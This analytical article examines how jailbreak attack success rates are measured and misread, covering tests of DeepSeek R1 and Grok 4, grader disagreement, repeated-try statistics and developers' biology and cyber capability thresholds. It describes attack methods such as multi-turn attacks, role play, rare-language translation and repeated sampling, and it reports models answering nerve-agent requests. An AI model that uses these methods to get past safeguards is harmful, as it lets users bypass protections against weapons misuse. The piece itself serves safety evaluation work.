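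*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reports that Grok 4 still answered a direct request about making a nerve agent in the days after xAI published the model card. About a week later it no longer did. Quick tests suggested that xAI was now blocking certain words and that the model sometimes refused on its own. The post's main complaint about the card is that xAI relied on safeguards to make the model safe but did not describe any tests in which people adapted their attacks to break them. An earlier post on the same blog, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, had called xAI's refusal rates dubious because Grok 4 did not refuse direct requests about the same nerve agent, though it allowed that xAI might be answering such requests on purpose, with safeguards that were narrow but effective.

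That charitable reading is hard to reconcile with xAI's framework, which lists producing the most tightly controlled chemical weapons, including nerve agents, among the steps that its filters should block. The framework permits answers that repeat information anyone can easily find with an internet search, so xAI might have defended a general answer, but the request was for detailed procedures.

### Why the results differ

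The system prompt is the single explanation for Grok 4's results with the strongest evidence, which comes from SplxAI's test. Changing only the system prompt raised the model's safety score in SplxAI's attack scenarios from 0.42 to 98.81. xAI reports the same effect in its own tests and attributes it to Grok 4 reasoning through the refusal policy before it answers.

This doesn't prove that the system prompt explains the whole difference between SplxAI's result and xAI's. SplxAI's prompt was for a finance chatbot, which has reason to turn away almost any question about weapons or drugs as off topic, while xAI's policy is for a general assistant that has to answer most questions about chemistry and crime. The card gives Grok 4's answer rate on xAI's requests only with the policy in place. xAI must have some idea of the rate without it, since it reported that the policy helps. In the framework,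 xAI also claims that its models tend to refuse malicious requests even without any safety-specific training data, which is hard to reconcile with SplxAI's top row.

The requests differed too. xAI says its test set contains only requests that show clear intent to commit a crime, and it praises Grok 4 for refusing only those. Most of the forum tester's requests expressed no criminal intent, and some claimed an educational purpose. A model that follows xAI's policy exactly could score 0.00 on the company's test and still answer many of the forum tester's questions. The AI Lab Watch author suggested the same explanation for the nerve agent answer, but it can't fully explain that answer, because xAI's filters for chemical weapons are supposed to work by subject, whatever the user's intent.

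xAI's card contains a measure of how much the choice of requests can matter. On the business interface, Grok 4 answered almost none of the company's crime requests and 14% of the AgentHarm tasks, with no jailbreak in either case. Nobody has published results for the forum tester's requests and xAI's requests on the same version of Grok 4, so the size of the effect in that comparison is unknown.

The attacks also differed. xAI inserted jailbreaks into single requests and found that a warning in the system prompt protected the model against "common" strategies. NeuralTrust spread its attack over a conversation and adjusted it when the first attempts failed. The xAI card reports no such test. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a later Cisco study of closed models, found that single-message and multi-message tests ranked the models in a different order. A low rate on single-message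 tests is therefore weak evidence about multi-message tests. However, NeuralTrust ran its tests without a system prompt, and no one has reported repeating them with xAI's refusal policy in place.

SplxAI's 99% success rate for hijacking and the 2% that xAI measured on AgentDojo are hardly measurements of the same thing. In AgentDojo, the system prompt gives the model a task, and the attack succeeds if the model abandons it. SplxAI's first level had no system prompt, so the model had no assigned task to abandon.

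Dates and filters explain some of the difference in results, but the sources don't show how much. All the July tests came at least a month before xAI's card. The forum tester noticed filters by 15 July, and the filters described in the card cover the same subjects. The company calls its filters "model-based", while the tester thought they worked by keyword, so xAI may have replaced the first version. xAI does not state whether the filters were switched on when it measured the answer rates. A nerve agent request got through after the card came out, which suggests that the filters alone could not account for those rates. A closed service can become more or less safe without any announcement, so test results can quickly go out of date.

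The weakest explanation is that the testers graded replies differently. xAI used a model as its grader and NeuralTrust's researchers judged replies by hand, while SplxAI and Promptfoo don't describe their grading. Different graders could disagree about a vague or partly helpful answer. None of the testers had a second grader assess another's replies, but when DeepSeek compared its automated grades for R1's tests with human ones, they agreed more than 95% of the time. Disagreement on that scale could shift a rate by a few points, far too little to turn 99% into 1%.

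## How well does an attack success rate measure the strength of safeguards?

An attack success rate can show that a model's safeguards are weak, if the attack took little effort and the testers checked the answers. It is much less useful for comparing models, because a tester's choices can move the rate by tens of percentage points for the same model. Low rates are the hardest to interpret, since a different attack might have worked.

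Cisco and many other testers calculate the rate like this:

attack success rate = requests for which at least one attempt succeeded ÷ requests tried

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the attack success rate is the fraction of requests a model eventually complies with, not the fraction of its replies that comply. A model that complies on the sixtieth attempt therefore counts the same as one that complies on the first.

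### Sampling error

Cisco tried 50 requests from a larger set, so its success rates have a margin of error. R1 answered all 50, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 93% to 100%, so the rate for the full set is probably in that range. The attack succeeded 13 times against o1-preview, which gives an interval of about 15% to 40%. These intervals are far apart, so chance can't explain why the attack worked so much more often on R1.

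Cisco's attack failed twice on Llama 3.1 405B and never on R1. If the two models were equally easy to jailbreak and the attack failed only twice in 100 requests, both failures would fall on the same model about half the time, so the result is no evidence of a difference (exact test, p ≈ 0.5). The attack failed seven times on GPT-4o. Chance alone would produce a gap that lopsided about once in 80 comparisons, and this evidence is weaker given that the team compared R1 with five models. The gaps between R1 and the other three models are too large to be chance.

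More requests would narrow these intervals. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) calculated that their 313 requests were enough to estimate an attack's average score to within about five percentage points, with 90% confidence in the worst case. The same formula gives almost 12 points for 50 requests. But a larger sample reduces only sampling error, so it would not have narrowed the gap between SplxAI's scores for Grok 4 with and without a system prompt.

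### The number of tries

A request counts as a success if any attempt works, so allowing more attempts raises the rate. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table shows how quickly this probability grows with k.

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 60 tries | 392 tries |
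|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 45% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The same safeguards can look strong or weak depending on how many attempts a test allows. If an attack gets past a model's safeguards once in 20 tries on average, and each try is independent, its success rate is 5% in a test that allows one attempt and about 95% in a test that allows 60.

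Real attacks don't fit the formula exactly. Cisco's algorithm refined its messages between tries, so its later tries were probably better than its earlier ones. Requests also differ in difficulty, which can greatly affect the result. For example, two models might each answer 10% of requests on a single try. If the first always answers the same 10 requests in every 100 and never answers the rest, its rate is still 10% after 50 tries per request. If the second has a 10% chance of answering any request on each try, its rate after 50 tries is above 99%.

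Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found something similar in Llama 2, an older Meta model. They asked it 100 harmful questions, 49 times each, at 49 different temperatures (settings that control how random its replies are). About 20% of single attempts succeeded at all but the highest temperatures. But the share of questions with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more questions had a small chance of getting a harmful answer instead of almost none.

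The team ran this experiment to check a published claim. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded on 89% of requests and an established attack on only 31%. Their method collected 392 replies to each request and needed only one to be harmful, while the older attack got a single reply. As the table shows, 392 replies would nearly always be enough even if only 1% of them were harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a medical trial that measures two-year survival on one treatment and three-year survival on another.

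They also found that repeating a plain request can work about as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. They sent Llama 2 each of the 160 requests from another study 50 times, unaltered and at a high temperature, and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader.

Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result at an ordinary temperature. Llama 2 answered none of their 50 requests when they asked each one once, but when they asked each one 100 times, their strictest automated grader found a harmful answer to half of them. In a separate test on another model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for one that hides it in a story. When they allowed each attack up to five replies per request, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and the story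 attack's rose to 66%. They also changed the rewriting attack's search, and they ran each experiment only once on small models, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

These results make Cisco's missing baseline more important. It would help to know how often R1 answered the plain requests, but a fair baseline would also give each request as many tries as the algorithm had, at a setting that lets the replies vary. Without one, readers can't tell how much of the 100% success rate came from the jailbreaks and how much from repeated tries.

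### The choice of requests

An attack success rate is also an average over the requests the testers chose. To build *HarmBench*, the set that Cisco used, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) summarised the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote requests that most reasonable people would not want a public model to fulfil. They tried to leave out requests with common innocent uses, such as help with writing encryption software. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), which uses HarmBench in its experiments, gives the number of requests in six of the categories. The remaining 100 requests concern copyright.

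| Category | Examples of what it covers | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Reproducing books and song lyrics | 100 | 25% |
| Cybercrime | Hacking, malware | 67 | 17% |
| Illegal activities | Fraud, theft, violent crime, trafficking | 65 | 16% |
| Misinformation | Propaganda, election interference, defamation | 65 | 16% |
| Chemical and biological | Weapons, but also illegal drugs | 56 | 14% |
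| Harassment and bullying | Hate speech, encouraging self-harm | 25 | 6% |
| General harm | Graphic content, privacy violations | 22 | 6% |

The category that covers chemical and biological weapons contains 56 requests, or 14% of the total, and some of those concern illegal drugs instead. No category covers nuclear or radiological weapons. A model that answered only those 56 requests would have an attack success rate of 14%, while a model that refused only those 56 would have a rate of 86%, although the first model would be more worrying.

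A random sample of 50 HarmBench requests would contain about seven on weapons or drugs on average. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), an unrelated study that drew such a sample, got eight, along with 13 on copyright. Cisco's sample may have had a different mix, because the company reported covering six categories of harm and HarmBench has seven. A random draw of 50 from the full set would miss copyright less than once in a million times and harassment about 3% of the time. Cisco may have left copyright out on purpose, in which case about nine of its 50 requests would concern weapons or drugs. Either way, its success rate includes only a handful of requests on the subject that matters most to a dangerous-capability threshold.

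Some test sets also include requests that aren't harmful. In the 160-question set that Chouldechova and colleagues used, one question under "Adult Content" asks for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten questions on political activities. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The earlier study had found a success rate of over 80% on the political questions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure of OpenAI's policy.

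The mix of topics matters most when testers use no jailbreak. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test of many AI systems, the systems gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of plain requests about violent crime, 3.7% of those about indiscriminate weapons and 20.3% of those about sexual content. Under attack the differences shrank, and the rate for every category was between about 15% and 23%. An average over all topics would hide that the rate for weapons rose at least fourfold while the rate for sexual content fell slightly.

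### What graders accept as success

An attack success rate depends on how each reply is judged. The simplest method is to search for refusal phrases and count every reply without one as a success. But a model can avoid refusing and still give no help. One study reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, most of the replies were vacuous or incoherent, which they call "empty jailbreaks".

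One study tested several automated graders against human scores. It paid five people to score 1,361 replies from 0 to 1 for how fully the jailbreak had succeeded, and treated the median score as correct. The replies covered four models and 17 kinds of jailbreak. A positive error means that the grader overstated the success of the attacks.

| Grader | What it looks for | Average error |
|---|---|---|
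| Phrase search | No standard refusal wording | +0.48 |
| GPT-4 Judge | How harmful the reply is | +0.21 |
| PAIR | Breach of ethical, legal or safety guidelines | +0.15 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | Content that the filter flags | −0.16 |
| HarmBench | An attempt to do what the request asked | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT | Specific and convincing help | +0.01 |

StrongREJECT, a grader designed by Souly and colleagues, uses a language model to score each reply on whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The final score is (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2, with specificity and convincingness rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero. The researchers had an interest in their own grader doing well, but HarmBench's grader did almost as well in the same comparison.

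HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the result is wrong, such as malicious code that doesn't run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safeguards from its ability. StrongREJECT requires an answer that could help, so a model can score low because its safeguards work or because it isn't capable enough. The HarmBench rule is better for measuring safeguards, because if a model tries to write malware and fails, its safeguards didn't stop it. The rule does exclude vague replies and replies that only discuss the subject.

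Cisco's "affirmative answer" could mean either HarmBench's standard or something looser. The company's use of people to verify the jailbreaks makes its result more credible, because grading errors add up when an attack gets many tries. If a grader wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as harmful, a model that never gave a harmful answer would have a measured attack success rate of about 70% after 60 tries.

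Nguyen and colleagues show that automated graders can disagree widely. They translated requests into four little-spoken languages and sent them to three models, for a total of 150 cases. A phrase search counted 144 successes (96%), a trained classifier counted 94 (63%), and a language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions counted 4 (2.7%). When the researchers looked at one model's final replies, they found that 31 of 50 had simply translated the request back into English. The StrongREJECT-style grader wasn't always the strictest, however. For the attack that hides requests in a story, it counted 56 successes in 150 cases, while the classifier counted none. Nguyen and colleagues did not check their graders against independent human labels, so their results don't show which grader is right.

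Even a grader with the same overall accuracy on two models can make one of them look safer. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected rate as

measured rate = (share of harmful replies caught × true rate) + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

In one example, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of the replies from each. If the grader catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured attack success rate is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% for the second model, the measured rate is 60%. In practice, researchers noticed that their graders often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of replying safely for a harmful answer. DeepSeek reported more than 95% agreement with human graders in its own tests, which limits the size of such errors but does not rule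 them out for a particular model. DeepSeek also used GPT-4o to grade GPT-4o's own replies, and researchers have found that models tend to favour their own output.

The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark* leaves out results for one category of attack, which relies on deceptive framing, because a problem with the grader made those results unreliable.

### The model, the prompt and the product

Testers can attack a bare model, a model with a system prompt, or a finished product with filters and account monitoring. All three tests are legitimate, but they measure different things. DeepSeek's figures for R1 without filters are relevant to someone who downloads the model, while its figures with filters are relevant to someone who uses the company's website.

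Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench mainly to test models without protections outside the model, but acknowledged that they could not do so for Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini because customers could not remove those services' filters. Cisco's comparison has the same problem if, as DeepSeek suspects, o1 also relied on an external filter. o1-preview's 26% attack success rate would then partly reflect that filter, and users could gain or lose its protection without any change in the model.

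Filters are also harder to test properly. Mazeika and colleagues explain that a fair test needs attacks designed for the particular filter, and that without them a tester can't tell whether a defence is strong or nobody has tried hard enough to break it.

Two "HarmBench scores" can measure different things. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page lists results for 81 models, obtained by asking the 400 questions directly and grading the replies with a separate safety classifier. The original HarmBench wraps the requests in 16 kinds of attack and uses its own grader. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

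### Comparing rates from different tests

Mazeika and colleagues found in 2024 that earlier papers had used at least nine different ways of testing. They also showed that the length of the replies alone could change a rate by up to 30% under the phrase-search method. They concluded that comparisons between papers were "effectively meaningless".

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates support a claim about which system is safer only if they meet two conditions. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A tester can meet the first condition by using the same kinds of request, the same number of tries and the same definition of success for every model. The second depends on well-chosen requests and on a grader that is equally reliable for each model.

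Cisco's table comes close to meeting the first condition, because the team used the same algorithm, temperature and benchmark for all six models. The second is harder to judge, because the post does not report how often the people checking the jailbreaks disagreed with the software, or for which models. Plausible grading errors probably would not eliminate the large gap between R1 and o1-preview, but a filter on o1-preview could explain some of it.

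Attack success rates from different firms are not directly comparable. Cisco's 100% for R1 is based on harmful requests and SplxAI's 99% for Grok 4 on planted instructions, so the two figures do not show that the models are equally weak. Promptfoo's pass rates for the two models are a better comparison because one company produced both, although it may have changed its tests in between.

### A cheap attack that never fails

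The firms can reply that their main finding doesn't depend on any comparison. An attack that costs almost nothing and always works shows that a model's safeguards are weak, whatever the margin of error. Cisco spent less than $50, which is less than a dollar for each R1 request, or less than 17 cents if the sum covered all 300 requests to the six models. Even if half of R1's answers were empty, a cheap automated attack would still have got past its safeguards 25 times out of 50.

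This reply is sound, and Chouldechova and colleagues allow for it. They exempt testing that serves as an "existence proof", which finds examples of bad behaviour without trying to measure how common they are. The forum tester's examples from Grok 4 are existence proofs, since a model that explains how to make a nerve agent in response to a plain request clearly has a hole in its safeguards.

A high success rate from a cheap attack means that the safeguards are no stronger than that attack, and a better attacker would do at least as well. A low rate shows only that one attack mostly failed on one budget. The near-zero answer rates that xAI reported for Grok 4 are therefore weaker evidence of strong safeguards than Cisco's result for DeepSeek R1 is of weak ones.

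The reply also proves less about R1 than the headlines suggested, because it applies almost as well to Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. An attack success rate of 100% is the maximum, so it doesn't show how weak R1's safeguards were.

### Measuring the effort an attack takes

One way to avoid this ceiling is to report how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting successes against the attacker's budget, so that readers can distinguish a model that complies immediately from one that complies only after many attempts. Cisco could have drawn such a curve if it had logged the attempts on each request. The researchers also suggest reporting how much time and computing an attack takes, and rating the severity of the harm separately from whether the model complied.

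For human attackers, the natural measure is the time a skilled person needs to find a working jailbreak. A tester might give several experts 40 hours each and record when each one first succeeds, whether the same jailbreak works on other requests, and how soon the developer blocks it. This would distinguish safeguards that hold for ten minutes from ones that hold for a week, even if the attack success rate was 100% in both cases.

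Some of the less quantified findings about Grok 4 are among the most informative about how much effort an attacker needs, such as the forum tester's success with plain requests and SplxAI's with an old public jailbreak. NeuralTrust's false start suggests that some of the model's defences did take a little effort to get past.

Effort is also an imperfect measure. Experts vary in skill, their time is expensive, and a test with only a few of them has a wide margin of error. The time needed to find a jailbreak also matters much less once someone publishes it, because everyone else can copy it. For example, the public jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro took later attackers almost no effort to use, however long it took to find.

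The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has tried to make such measurements part of a larger process. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a step-by-step plan for evaluating safeguards, on the view that progress depends on first stating the problem clearly. The institute counts filters as well as refusals as safeguards, so a test of the model without its filters would provide only part of the evidence.

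None of the firms that tested R1 or Grok 4 began by stating what the safeguards were supposed to prevent, against whom and for how long. xAI's release condition of an answer rate below 1 in 20 comes closest, but it doesn't specify an attacker's time or skill. A model could meet it and still be jailbroken by someone who tries 60 times, because a 5% chance per try becomes about 95% over 60 independent tries.

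The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* discusses how to use such results in decisions and gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A developer making this kind of argument would have to explain why the effort its testers needed would stop or expose most of the people likely to misuse the model, not just cite a low attack success rate.

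## Can an attack success rate show that a capability threshold has been crossed?

An attack success rate alone can't show that a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. Developers define these thresholds by what a model could do without safeguards, and they usually remove its refusals before testing it, so the refusal rate doesn't affect the result. But if experts check a jailbroken answer and find it correct and hard to obtain elsewhere, the model must be at least that capable.

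### How developers define thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's documents, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, has probably crossed CB-1.

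A model reaches the CB-2 threshold if it can replace the scarce experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. This comparison assumes that the best AI otherwise available dates from 2023, so a model can reach the threshold even if a rival's model is already as helpful. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the previous version of the policy had a looser description, about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams".

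OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical. The company doesn't release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risks, and a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, defines a Critical model in cybersecurity as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, but two weeks later OpenAI still used the Critical level to classify its GPT-6 Astra model.

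Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". The company sets each level by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks.

None of these definitions depends on refusals. Safeguards become a requirement only once a model reaches the level, an approach Anthropic has called "if-then". xAI differs by making a low answer rate a condition for release.

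### Testing a biology threshold step by step

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, shows how a company applies such a threshold. The company's threshold at the time resembled CB-1 but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

Testers start with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the model and what currently stops them. Here the potential attacker is a person with some scientific training who wants to make a known weapon. The testers then need questions about the points where that person would get stuck. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) shows how a test can miss these points. One common benchmark tests whether the model can find errors inserted into published laboratory procedures, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

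Next, the testers remove the refusals, which they can do by using a "helpful-only" version of the model that has learned to follow instructions but not to decline dangerous ones. Suppose a capable model knows the answers to 80 of 100 dangerous questions but refuses 90% of them, and a weak model knows 20 and never refuses. With refusals left on, the capable model would score about 8 and the weak one 20, so the weak model would appear more capable. Google DeepMind first assesses the risk a model would pose without mitigations, and later the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

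The testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, because its score can vary considerably with how they ask and how long it may reason. Google DeepMind gives models extra computing power and scaffolding, which is software that helps a model use tools or work through a task in stages. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below its published results in their standard set-up, so they also tested it at its highest reasoning setting. Testing only in the standard set-up could have wrongly placed the model below the threshold.

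A benchmark score is hard to interpret without a human comparison. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems, and expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Ho and Berg consider the test more informative than the other common benchmarks, on which models have achieved near-perfect scores. A developer can also run an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

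Anthropic ran a trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helps people with planning and acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, and one of Anthropic's markers of significant additional risk was a fivefold increase in that score. Ho and Berg point out that this would require a score of 125%, which is possible only if the scale goes above 100%, and Anthropic did not publish the scale. They found that companies' published accounts of biology tests often leave out such details, including how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's ability.

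The developer has to make a judgement. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its own assessments often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of stronger protections, as a precaution because it decided that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". It did not claim that the model had crossed the threshold. Ho and Berg examined the biology tests of eight companies and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still considered Anthropic's decision largely justified, because the tests could not rule out the possibility. Poor scores are good evidence that a model adds little risk, but high scores are hard to interpret.

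Jailbreaks become relevant once the developer has made this decision. Under Anthropic's policy, the developer of a model that reaches CB-1 should show that its restrictions are hard to get round "reliably, sustainably" by jailbreaking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) likewise describes evaluating both the model and its safeguards at each stage of development. An attack success rate is therefore evidence about whether the safeguards on a model already over a threshold are good enough, but it doesn't help decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

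### Refusal and ability in real models

Attack success rates don't track dangerous ability. Some models near a capability threshold are easy to jailbreak and others are hard, and the same is true of models far from one. The three percentages in the table come from a single Enkrypt AI test of CBRN requests.

| | Refuses most harmful requests | Answers most harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | Claude Opus 4: 14.3%, released under ASL-3 | Grok 4 in July 2025: expert-level biology scores, few refusals in outside tests |
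| Lower ability | Claude Sonnet 4: 19.7%, released without ASL-3 protections | GPT-4.1: 72.8%, released before OpenAI rated any model High in biology |

For *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025), Kumar, Birur and colleagues at Enkrypt AI wrote 200 requests, divided equally between chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, and added 180 from an existing benchmark. They sent each request to ten models in three forms: plainly worded, disguised, and placed inside layers of role play. Two raters judged each of the 11,400 replies safe or unsafe, and largely agreed. For the company's own 200 requests, the median attack success rate rose from 33.8% with plain wording to 86.0% with role play.

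Claude Opus 4 was the most resistant of the ten models, with attack success rates of 2% to 28% depending on the attack and the set of requests. Mistral Small was the least resistant, at 89% to 96%. The 14.3% average for Claude Opus 4 comes from a press release reproduced in CIO Influence's *Enkrypt AI Releases Groundbreaking CBRN Red Teaming Study*. The release also says that rates ranged from 18.9% to 84.3%, which can't be right if one model scored 14.3%. The paper supports the finding that Claude Opus 4 was the most resistant, but the model's exact average is uncertain.

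The press release gives the study's title as "A Red Team Study on CBRN Capabilities Among Frontier Models", but the study, like the earlier jailbreak tests, counted unsafe replies whether or not they were accurate. Kumar and colleagues write that developers' frameworks lack verifiable measures of a model's "propensity" to cause harm and that their research aims to fill this gap. Propensity is a reasonable word for what they measured, but capability thresholds concern what a model is able to do. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of the ten models, so it would have been the last to get ASL-3 protections if that rate had been the test.

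Claude Opus 4 may also have scored well partly because Anthropic considered it dangerous and so gave it ASL-3 protections, which include filters. The filters probably aren't the main reason, because Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well without them. But a developer that finds a model is close to a threshold has a reason to strengthen its safeguards, which should lower the model's attack success rate.

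OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a clearer example of the same effect. In August 2026, OpenAI said that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September, after further tests, it designated Astra its first Critical model and required stronger safeguards. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so someone who judged Astra only by how often it refused to write hacking tools might conclude that it was among the safer models for cybersecurity, even though OpenAI considers it the most capable model it has released.

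The right-hand column of the table is less certain than the left. Grok 4's placement rests on xAI's report that its biology knowledge exceeded expert baselines, not on a finding about a threshold. GPT-4.1's placement is an inference from dates. It came out in April 2025, and Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI warned about biological risk from its models in June and rated ChatGPT Agent High in July. The four examples show that a measure of refusal can't substitute for a measure of ability, or the reverse, but they can't show how often refusal and ability go together across the industry.

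### What people can do with a model's answers

Even accurate answers may not produce uplift, because a person also has to carry out the instructions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this question. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

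The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety filters. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: rate the researchers expected | 40.4% | 18.8% |
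| Core tasks: actual rate | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells: everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells: people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) |

On the main outcome, the measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76). The AI group did better at growing cells, but the difference was statistically significant only among regular attenders.

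A null result from so few successes is weak evidence that the models were useless. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers therefore combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after they had seen the results. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, which suggests that the models helped people get started even when they did not finish.

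Participants had no trouble getting answers. They sent the models an average of 23 messages a day, and the models gave useful step-by-step help with routine procedures such as growing cells. The models did much worse on a task that involved analysing genetic sequences, often giving incorrect sequences and recommending the wrong materials. A grader who checked only whether the models had tried to answer would have counted these replies as successes. The AI group requested materials for that task sooner than the other group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. People who used the models more did not perform better, and both groups considered YouTube the most helpful resource.

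The trial doesn't show how much AI would help a real attacker. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which may have removed the obstacles that a model's advice would have helped with most, or ones it could not have helped with. They also warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since people are likely to get better at using AI. The models date from mid-2025, and Claude Mythos Preview has probably crossed CB-1, which suggests that later models may help more.

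### What a jailbreak costs in quality

A jailbroken answer may also be worse than the same model would give if it were willing to help. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss without asking for anything dangerous. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems. They then jailbroke the models and checked whether the answers were right. The "jailbreak tax" is the proportion of the model's original accuracy that it loses:

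jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) ÷ original accuracy

The researchers calculated the tax using only replies in which the jailbreak got an answer, so refusals lowered the attack's success rate but didn't affect the tax.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. One jailbreak, in which another AI model keeps rewriting the request until it works, reduced accuracy by 91% relative to that baseline, which would leave it at about 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. The researchers found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy, so two attacks with the same success rate could produce answers of very different quality.

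Cisco based the algorithm it used against R1 on Tree of Attacks with Pruning, one of the methods that reduced accuracy in this study. In tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, this attack and another got answers to more than 99% of questions, but jailbreaking reduced accuracy by up to 26%. On the hardest mathematics problems, the pruning method reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by more than 40%. Cisco's attack may likewise have made R1's answers to the 50 requests worse. The size of any loss is unknown, because Cisco measured only whether R1 complied, and R1 may react differently from the models in this study.

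Later evidence suggests that jailbreaks reduce accuracy less as models improve. Zhu and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five question sets on biological knowledge and scientific reasoning. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. The loss was larger on questions that required more reasoning. It averaged 40% even for a version of Opus 4.6 in a preliminary test on a longer task that required the model to act in several steps.

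The earlier study had found no such improvement in larger Llama models. The attacks may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which hid the request in a code, and weaker models sometimes failed because they couldn't decode it. Models don't need to decode anything when an attack only changes the context of a request.

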